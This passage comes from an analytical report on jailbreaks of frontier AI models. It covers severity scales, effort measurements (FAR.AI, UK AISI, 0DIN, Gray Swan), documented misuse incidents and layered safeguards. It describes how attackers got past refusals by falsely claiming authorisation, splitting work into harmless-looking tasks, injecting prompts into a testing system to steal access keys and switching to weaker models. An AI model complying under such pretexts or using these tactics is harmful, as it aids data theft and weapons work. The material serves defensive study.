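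### What a single total leaves out

Any formula that combines several scores also sets how much a change in one counts relative to a change in another. In JEF, defeating one more vendor out of five adds 0.5 points, as does improving the quality of the output by about 17 percentage points. It is hard to see why those two changes should be equally serious. On its own, the formula would also give 7.0 to a technique that worked everywhere but produced nothing useful, although 0DIN's minimum marks for quality should keep such submissions out.

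On the discoverability axis in Anthropic's draft, a technique can score 0 if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and it gets full marks if the researcher publishes it. This reflects the immediate risk, but a finder who stays quiet may see the report go to the back of the queue, and publishing would move it forward. The same jailbreak can also fit both ends of the axis. Many programmers might stumble on the rewording that got past Fable 5, which supports full marks, but trusted researchers at Amazon reported it privately, which supports 0. Ease of discovery should probably take priority, because a technique that anyone can find by accident won't stay secret.

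People who sort hundreds of reports need a single number or level for each jailbreak. Publishing the component scores with it, as security teams already do with CVSS, lets readers see whether a "medium" jailbreak helps many attackers a little or a few attackers a lot. Readers can also apply different weights.

### Who does the scoring

AI developers wrote both of the industry scales and will usually be the ones using them to score jailbreaks of their own models. Gleave complains that developers already grade reported jailbreaks with their own opaque rubrics, and he wants them to publish those rubrics. Resilient Cyber expects people to doubt the scales' credibility, as they do when software vendors maintain their own severity scales.

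Anthropic's rule that assessors can only raise a calculated level offers some protection, because a developer can't lower an alarming result afterwards. It doesn't protect against scores that are too low from the start. A biased judgement would do the most damage on capability gain, since a single 0 there closes the case. Outsiders also find this axis the hardest to check, because they would need the prompts, the jailbroken output and a fair test of other models on the same task.

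Developers have the advantage of holding the usage records and having the access to their own models that a proper assessment requires, and they can act at once. A published scale is also clearly better than words like "minor". In June, critics of Anthropic could only dispute the label. With component scores, they could accept that the Amazon jailbreak was narrow and still challenge the score for capability gain, and a second laboratory could settle much of that dispute by rerunning the comparison.

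Resilient Cyber would rather see an independent standards group take over, preferably OWASP. Its author discloses being a founding member of OWASP's scoring project. The project also includes people from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so developers would still have a say, alongside government agencies, a bank and a university. Others have proposed that independent bodies grade individual jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber worries most that every developer and regulator will use a different scale. This has arguably begun, since there are already three scales and a fourth is on the way.

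### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

Neither industry scale applies to biological or chemical weapons, although developers treat these as seriously as cyberattacks. JEF, the third scale, includes tests on a nerve agent and anthrax, but they measure how much of the expected content appears in an answer, not how much the answer would add to what someone could already do.

Starting with cybersecurity is defensible because an assessor can run other models and scanners on the same code and see within hours whether they find the same flaw. Nobody can safely check a biological weapon design by building the weapon, so a score for biology would have to rely more on expert judgement or on experiments with harmless substitutes. The four axes might also work for biology, but ease of weaponization would need a new definition, because a person with perfect instructions would still have to obtain materials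 and do the laboratory work.

The gap matters most for techniques that work in several fields. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports that attacks designed with experts' help were far more likely than randomly assembled ones to succeed in three or more risk areas at once. An assessor who scored such an attack only for its cyber uses might find that it gave hackers nothing new and record it as CJS-0, even if it also got the model to give dangerous answers about biology.

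## How much effort does it take to jailbreak current models?

Since testers keep finding jailbreaks in every developer's models, much of a safeguard's value comes from the work it creates for an attacker. Researchers measure that work in expert hours, money or computing time, or they count how many known techniques still succeed. These measures can give opposite impressions of the same model. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but FAR.AI found none when it later tried 1,500 attacks on the model.

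### FAR.AI's search with public techniques

FAR.AI's leaderboard simulates an attacker with little skill but good software. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so they tried only a sample. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

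The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in one domain.

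| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the red-teamer's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimated) |

The red-teamer's set was half the size of the random one, so comparing counts understates how much experience helped. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The red-teamer had not tailored the set to any model, so an attacker who targeted a specific model might do even better.

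Biology was the exception, as random search found no universal jailbreak for it in any of the four models, including Grok. The red-teamer's set had produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore overstates the result by describing $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

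The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. An automated grader judged the answers, and people who checked 600 of its verdicts found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it made errors at those rates throughout, a technique that scored 75% would really have succeeded on about 98% of requests. The zeros are less doubtful, because the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

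Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is fair, since the graders checked whether an answer was detailed and relevant, not whether it was correct or gave an attacker anything new. But differences in severity don't explain why the same 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for two of its competitors.

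### What the dollar figures measure

To get the $58 and $278 averages, FAR.AI divided what it spent attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagined someone who tries combinations one at a time, checks each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly

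cost = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before a success

with an upward adjustment if many of the successful combinations are near-duplicates. By this method, a first universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and leaving out biology. Without the quick check on eight requests, the attacker would spend about 5 to 11 times as much.

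The choice of method even changes which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards, the lowest figure among its four domains, but the estimate for a first cyber jailbreak is $206, the highest. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been variations on one another, which would lower the average cost but make the first one harder to find.

The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound on an attacker's average spending. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate is very likely below 3 in 1,000, and Timm and colleagues calculated what an attacker would spend on average at that rate. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have been ten times as high for the same models. A lucky attacker could also spend less than the average, since at a rate of 3 in 1,000 the chance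 of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 attempts is about 26%.

FAR.AI gets its headline gap of more than a hundredfold by comparing this bound with Grok's average cost. Using the estimate for a first jailbreak for all the models still gives a gap of at least 87-fold in a typical domain, so the broad conclusion holds.

All these prices cover only the fees for using the models, not the work of building FAR.AI's software, the attacker's time, or the cost of replacing any accounts the provider closes. FAR.AI presents them as a measure of relative difficulty, not a market price.

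### Expert hours

UK AISI has mostly measured effort by how long its own specialists take to jailbreak a model, which Davies calls a rough metric. The Decoder reports that the specialists' jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version of the safeguards worked because of a configuration problem, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

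UK AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also often took only hours to develop. OpenAI adds that the jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's skill on public hacking benchmarks, so they did not seem to make its answers worse.

The time needed to jailbreak a single model can vary greatly by subject. In his December 2025 talk, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. This is partly why a screenshot of a model being abusive is poor evidence about its safeguards against biological weapons. The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate work on particular risks, not to models becoming more capable. In data from a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in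 capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (he gives an R² of 0.097).

Developing the GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours, so it cost less than FAR.AI's $14,200 unless the experts' time cost more than about $2,400 an hour. But the six hours don't include the years Davies's team had already spent learning to attack models, and few criminals could hire people with the same experience.

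### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, days after its launch, and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI had by then worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, which may partly explain why the two groups' results differ. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on all the requests in its test, while FAR.AI required success on only three quarters, so a looser definition of success at UK AISI does not explain the difference.

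The attackers differed in how far they could adapt to a model's replies. FAR.AI fixed its combinations in advance and scripted even the follow-up messages. UK AISI's experts could look at why an attempt had failed and try something else. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

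The attacks in FAR.AI's test used mostly public components, which developers could also have studied, whereas UK AISI spends much of its time looking for new attacks. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI's testers also had inside information about the safeguards, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, while FAR.AI sent its prompts through the ordinary API.

Together, the tests suggest that someone combining public techniques without adapting them would probably have failed to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, while a skilled team with inside information could find one in hours. Most serious attackers fall between these cases, and neither test measures how long they would need. FAR.AI's test is more informative when a model fails it, because a failure shows that low-effort, widely known methods work, while a pass doesn't show that the model would stop a determined expert.

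### Computing time

Developers also search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running one Nvidia A100 chip for 80 years.

UK AISI's experts broke the model within hours, so an attacker does not need 80 years of computing. GPU-hours measure how much computing OpenAI used to search for weaknesses, and a large search can miss one that a person notices quickly. They are also hard to compare between models. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its work on GPT-6 Astra, but that includes only the computing used by the model under attack, and the company says its newer automated attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing.

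Automation could still reduce the need for scarce experts. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is one of the attacks Timm and colleagues excluded. If criminals could run such tools cheaply, the hours a specialist needs to break a safeguard would become a less useful guide to the protection it offers.

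### Counts of known techniques

0DIN found that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. This drop fits other evidence that Anthropic's safeguards have improved, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN, which sells such tests, also doesn't state how many jailbreaks its catalogue contained or how often one had to succeed to be counted.

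Even a complete count would measure resistance to old techniques. If a developer trains its next model to resist a known jailbreak, the count goes down, but an attacker might find a new jailbreak just as easily as before.

Results for Opus 4.8 depend heavily on the test. 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks, FAR.AI found no universal ones, and the strongest attack in Franco's study got harmful answers to 11.5% of requests. These results are compatible because a technique can work on some requests, and so appear in a catalogue of working jailbreaks, while falling far short of the three quarters of a domain needed to count as universal. Franco's attacker wasn't using one reusable technique, so its success rate doesn't conflict with FAR.AI's finding.

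### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) argues that benchmarks with fixed attacks create a false sense of security. Zou works at Gray Swan, which sells security testing and runs public contests in which people try to make AI agents break their rules. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email or editing files. In one contest, contestants made all 50 agents break their rules, 60,000 times in total, or about once in every 25 conversations. It would be accurate to report either that every agent failed or that about 96% of conversations ended without a violation.

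Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. An attacker can therefore practise on a model whose provider watches less closely and bring only the most promising attacks to a well-defended one. The provider of the well-defended model may see only a small part of the work behind a successful jailbreak.

Conversation length also matters. Cisco (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages, and found that results for one do not predict results for the other. The multi-message attacks had a success rate 55 percentage points higher against Gemini 3 Pro, the largest difference, but 35 points lower against Amazon's Nova Lite. A model's ranking on single-message attacks may therefore not hold once an attacker can reply. Cisco sells AI security products, but its result agrees with the contrast between FAR.AI's and UK AISI's tests.

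### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It is the company's first model to reach its Critical level of cyber capability, which is above the High level of GPT-5.6, so a jailbreak of Astra could give an attacker more capability than a jailbreak of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

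Comparisons of this kind can make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI built the fixed jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from prompts that automated attackers had designed to beat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. It also ran a test with attackers that adjust to the model's answers over several messages, and Astra did better than its predecessors on that test too.

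Four private red-teaming organisations then attacked Astra with its safeguards in place. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model's skill largely intact. OpenAI's own staff and automated attackers, who could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found some jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against those techniques.

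This is a better result than GPT-5.6's, but the two are hard to compare directly. UK AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.6, but the jailbreak section of Astra's system card doesn't describe any test by UK AISI. If they didn't attack Astra in the same way, the lack of similar findings is weak evidence that they would have failed.

### Prompt injection and the models of late 2026

Tests of prompt injection often report effort as the number of attempts an attacker needs. Gray Swan's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, put the success rate at 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred more than 99%. The much lower reported figure for a hundred suggests that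 some situations were far harder to attack than others, so trying again helped less and less.

Participants in a larger contest found weaknesses in every model it covered. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models without the user noticing. Gray Swan ran the contest, and the research team also included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and CAISI.

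Gray Swan later reused 1,810 attacks from its contests to test GPT-6 Astra. The attacks succeeded within 15 attempts an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but people had written these attacks against other models, so an attacker working on Astra itself might do better.

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports that Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's models did well on prompt injection, with rates of 2.3% for Argon and 2.5% for Carbon. These low rates don't show how easily a user could jailbreak the same models, because a persistent user can still jailbreak a model that has learned to ignore instructions hidden in a web page. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

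FAR.AI's July ranking may already be out of date. In August, the security company F5 (2026) agreed with it, putting Fable 5 at the top of its own security table and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later version of the table, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has Grok 4.7 in third place with a score of 93.31, slightly above Claude Fable 5.1's 92.30. F5's index measures resistance to common attacks, so it doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would withstand experts, but the $58 price for Grok 4.5 is no longer a safe guide to xAI's newer models. Astra's gains may not have lasted either, since OpenAI reported that jailbreak resistance slipped with GPT-6.2.

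## Have jailbreaks of deployed models led to harm?

Attackers have jailbroken commercial AI models and used them to steal data from real organisations. The best-documented cases all involve hacking. No public case appears to connect a jailbreak to a biological or chemical attack, though former members of a terrorist group say they got past chatbots' safeguards while seeking help with weapons.

Much of the misuse that developers report doesn't seem to have needed a jailbreak. Some users sent requests that looked innocent, and others used a model with weak safeguards or none. Better protection against jailbreaks would have done little to stop either group.

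### Intrusions that began with a jailbreak

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. It believes the Chinese state sponsors the hackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says they claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate.

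Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company closed the accounts over the following ten days, which limited the campaign but came too late to prevent the first intrusions.

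The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, and it doesn't measure what the group could have achieved without Claude. A well-funded state group could presumably have hired more hackers, and this one relied mostly on open-source tools. Claude also made up some results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

A breach of Mexican government agencies caused a much larger known loss. *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the findings of Gambit Security, the Israeli firm that discovered the breach. The attackers sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts. It refused to help at first, but they overcame its refusals by claiming to have permission to test the systems. They took 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and vehicle records. Gambit counts 195 million stolen identities, but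 Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure probably includes duplicates or old records. Anthropic said it had investigated and banned the accounts.

Gambit also says the attackers used ChatGPT to analyse data and work out which credentials they needed. OpenAI says its models refused the attempts it identified as breaking its rules. Both statements could be true if some of the requests looked harmless.

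The clearest evidence of what a model contributed to an attack comes from the case of an amateur hacker. According to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, the owner of a compromised server contacted the research group OALABS, and the investigation exposed the hacker's full prompt history. His instructions were vague and full of typos, and Claude Opus wrote all the code. He reached data from at least 14 companies, but his attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed. He too had claimed to be an authorised tester. Claude kept refusing only when he targeted an individual and their family, because authorised tests don't do that. With so little skill, he would probably have achieved far less without AI.

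A false claim of authorisation therefore worked for a state-backed group, a criminal gang and a beginner. The security company LayerX reported the same weakness to Anthropic in spring 2026, and it had still not been fixed weeks later, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. A fix could also stop companies from using Claude to test their own networks, so the weakness comes from the dual-use problem as much as from neglect.

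In November 2026 the non-profit Malbear Labs described another long attack, which used a jailbroken DeepSeek model (Mascellino, 2026, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*). Its founder, Anna Pham, found the attacker's server during a routine check of a threat database. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* adds that the model refused nothing in more than 70 sessions. It gained access to millions of patient records and extracted thousands of telephone billing and device records. Pham believes the operator would have needed a team to do as much in two weeks without AI. The jailbreak's contribution is less clear, because the model might have complied with many of the requests anyway.

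### Boko Haram

The evidence on Boko Haram comes from interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, conducted by Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's factions used chatbots for tactical planning and weapons support, including the design of explosive devices. Members got around safeguards with jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Islamic State has reportedly offered training in jailbreaking since 2023 and taught Boko Haram commanders.

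Some members may not have needed the training. One told Juelich that a person could just ask the chatbot how to build a bomb and it would explain, ADF Magazine reports. That is plausible even for more recent models. The watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models over 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses and got usable information in response to 32% of the requests, according to DW.

The militants already had the internet and experienced commanders. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich says the chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. The factions invested in training and dedicated units, which is good evidence that they valued this help but weaker evidence that it made attacks deadlier, since a former fighter can rarely know whether a device would have worked without it. Without records of the conversations, nobody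 can check which answers came from jailbreaks or whether they were correct. The interviewees' involvement seems to have ended by 2024, so they were describing older models.

### Russian-speaking criminals

Gleave writes that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but gives no details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes one Russian-speaking criminal operation at length without mentioning a jailbreak of Claude.

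The criminals stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. They then used prompt injection against an AI company's automated testing system and obtained the access keys it held for several providers' models. Using AI agents for much of the work, they attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in an unsuccessful attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

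The same report describes data thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for extortion. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, and again the report doesn't mention a jailbreak. Anthropic may have left out the technique to avoid teaching it, or Claude may have complied with plain requests. The second would arguably be worse news about Claude's safeguards, because the criminals wouldn't have had to defeat them.

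### Requests that looked innocent

Many harmful projects consist mostly of ordinary tasks. A scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate messages and make fake identities more convincing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). Any single translation request could have come from an honest business. OpenAI investigated only after a tip from WhatsApp, which could see a different part of the operation.

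Influence campaigns also depend on routine writing. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a Russian front organisation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that much of its published research came from local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. The organisation used ChatGPT behind the scenes, for example for internal reports and fake leaked documents.

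| Case | What the model contributed | How it came to light | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodian scam network | Translation, messages, fake identities | Tip from WhatsApp | Possibly hundreds of people targeted; losses unverified |
| Russian front organisation | Internal reports, fake documents | OpenAI investigation | Probably prompted public comments by politicians in several countries |
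| China-based dating apps | Conversations for over 4,700 fake users | Anthropic investigation | At least 25,000 people talked to them; total losses not published |
| Yemeni weapons group | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Anthropic investigation | A rocket test that appears to have failed |

The Yemeni case is a borderline example of jailbreaking. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group concealed the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions. Within hours of the failed test, they went back to Claude to find out what had gone wrong.

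An Iranian malware developer used the same approach. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits its safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work into smaller tasks. Tests that send a model one harmful question at a time would miss this weakness.

### Moving to a weaker model

Attackers can also avoid a model's safeguards by using another model. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request involving a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The request had come through a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The platform's developer then set up a competitor's more permissive model to answer the requests Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days.

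In another case, classifiers stopped a researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models to plan experiments on bird flu. The researcher instead used two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help. Anthropic doesn't claim that either group of scientists intended harm, and both projects could have served public health. In both cases a safeguard reduced the help the scientists received, though in the chikungunya case it reduced only the help that came from Anthropic.

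Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. A security executive quoted in the Indian Express reprint said this had been very complicated a year earlier but people could now do it from a phone. Other attackers steal access to someone else's model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack program that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy server. The program's operators had included a jailbreak in case the stolen model had safeguards, and the attack would have been blamed on another company's account. The decoy never carried out the instructions, so this was an attempt with no proven victim.

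### What the incident record leaves out

The number of cases in developers' reports is a poor estimate of how much misuse takes place, because developers can report only what they detect and they choose what to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases for its September report, not typical ones. Even so, neither the Mexican breach nor OALABS's amateur hacker is among the report's cyber case studies, although both involved Claude.

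Larger samples also cover only attackers who were caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Of these, 67.3% had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). If Claude's monitoring is better at detecting malware than stolen identities or fraud, malware will look more common than it is.

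Careless attackers are also easier to find. Pham came across an exposed server, and OALABS's hacker revealed his name by asking Claude to edit his CV. Someone who used a jailbreak successfully, hid the purpose and kept the output private might leave no recognisable trace. When an attacker uses stolen access, the logs point to the legitimate owner. In one of Anthropic's cases, an activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys.

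No single developer sees a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Companies may also have reasons not to investigate closely. Gleave cites legal scholars who warn that a written record of known risks could later help people suing the developer. On the other hand, developers like to publicise the threats they have stopped, and security companies have products to sell.

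Attackers' own claims can also make the harm look greater than it was. In the Latin American campaign, Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything in the operators' internal reports.

The hardest question is what would have happened without the model. Anthropic tries to judge this from an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no identical attacker without AI for comparison. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that hackers were mostly using AI to speed up or expand established methods, according to CyberScoop. That help can still matter, because an old method can do much more damage when one person can use it against dozens of targets at once.

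### Two readings of the record

The record supports some optimism about safeguards. Classifiers pushed the bird flu researcher onto weaker models, and Claude refused most of the Iranian developer's open requests. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in the period its September report covers. A model's help may not be enough to cause harm. The Yemeni group used Claude to develop guidance software, but its rocket test appears to have failed. Biological weapons also require materials and laboratory work.

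The opposing view is that the record of harm lags behind what models can do. Juelich's study appeared in July 2026 but describes events from 2024 or earlier. Fable had been public for only about nine weeks by the end of August, so its nearly clean record is weak evidence of safety. The kind of automated attack that Anthropic first saw from a state-backed group in September 2025 had spread to students and a lone activist within a year. Gleave notes that some former Boko Haram members told Juelich they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons, so the lack of attacks doesn't show that such people aren't interested.

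Attackers have used jailbroken models in hacks where victims lost data, and only the amount of extra harm is in dispute. For biological and chemical weapons, the record doesn't show whether safeguards have prevented harm. Attacks with these weapons were very rare before chatbots existed, so a few years without one would be likely even if safeguards were poor.

Better data could help show whether safeguards are working or the record is lagging. For each model, developers could publish how many suspected attempts they see, how many they block and how many get useful answers, using the same detection method over time. If safeguards are working, attempts on well-defended models should keep failing while more of the successful misuse moves to weaker ones. If the record is lagging, searching old conversations with newer detection tools should uncover serious cases that developers missed. Developers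 can run such searches only while they still have the data, and Anthropic's retention rule for Fable covers just 30 days.

Investigators could also start from the harm by taking a random sample of serious data breaches, whether or not anyone suspects AI, and looking for signs that a model helped. Some of the cases might come from incident reports that companies are required to file. This approach wouldn't rely on developers' choices, but it would still miss attackers who left no evidence of the tools they used.

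The jailbreak's own contribution is easier to test. Where investigators have the full prompts, as in the DeepSeek and OALABS cases, they could replay the tasks on an isolated copy of the victim's network, running the model with and without the jailbreak. They could then give people of similar skill the same tasks with ordinary tools. If the model completes the attack without the jailbreak, the safeguards were too weak to matter. If people with ordinary tools do equally well, the model may have added little beyond convenience.

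## What do layered defences need against attackers who adapt?

The attackers in the recorded cases rarely gave up after a refusal. They claimed to have permission, split a project into harmless-looking tasks, opened new accounts or switched to a weaker model. No single safeguard stops all these tactics. A layered defence works only if a tactic that gets past one layer is likely to fail against another.

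### What each layer catches and misses

| Layer | What it works from | What tends to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | False stories and disguised requests |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | The text going in and coming out | Disguised text, and projects spread over several conversations |
| Classifiers on internal activity | Patterns in the model's calculations as it writes | Requests whose patterns resemble harmless work |
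| Review across conversations | An account's history | Single requests, and work divided among accounts |
| Account enforcement | Signs of misuse from the other layers | Stolen accounts and new ones |
| Verified access | Evidence of who someone is and what they do | A dishonest professional, or a thief with a professional's login |

Refusal training can teach a model to consider a whole conversation. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a simulated user who asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had assembled. Without any classifiers, it responded harmlessly to 97.1% of single harmful requests in seven languages. Fable 5 did no better with its classifiers on (96.9%), presumably because they cover only a few dangerous subjects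 and the test covered 16 policy areas. The main weakness of refusal training is that the model has to judge a person's purpose largely from what that person tells it.

Classifiers on requests and answers don't rely on the model to refuse, but they may need time to recognise a dangerous project. In one benchmark, Fable 5 had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns. The testing company 10a Labs found that the classifiers reacted to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared. An attacker who moves each piece to a new conversation would give them less evidence of that pattern.

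Activation classifiers use the intermediate results of a model's calculations, known as activations. In principle, activations can reveal the subject of a disguised request, because the model has to work out what the request means before it can answer. OpenAI trains a separate classifier for each model that uses one, since activation patterns differ between models.

Review across conversations usually comes too late to stop an individual answer, but it can expose a project that someone has spread over weeks. Such review is harder when a business builds its own service on a model, because thousands of people may share one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

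OpenAI can take several steps short of banning an account, such as monitoring it more closely, blocking requests more strictly or inviting the user to apply for verified access. The company calls enforcement a coarse tool for dual-use work because automated systems may flag a legitimate security researcher. Verified access partly addresses this by giving approved users help with some sensitive work, while monitoring continues and the most dangerous requests stay blocked. A criminal who stole an approved account would get the same help, so OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme to turn on extra account security.

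OpenAI also lets people in ChatGPT and its coding product retry a blocked request on a less capable model, much as blocked requests to Fable 5 are sent to Opus. In both cases the safeguard may reduce the help an attacker gets without removing it. That is acceptable only if the weaker model can't help an attacker do serious damage.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The public record of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers shows in unusual detail how attackers broke them and how Anthropic rebuilt them. The classifiers are named after their constitution, a written set of rules that describes permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses these rules to generate large numbers of sample requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. To cover a new threat, staff can revise the rules and generate new samples.

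The version that Anthropic published in January 2025 had one classifier that checked requests and another that checked answers as the model wrote them. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers added about 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made them hard to use in a commercial product.

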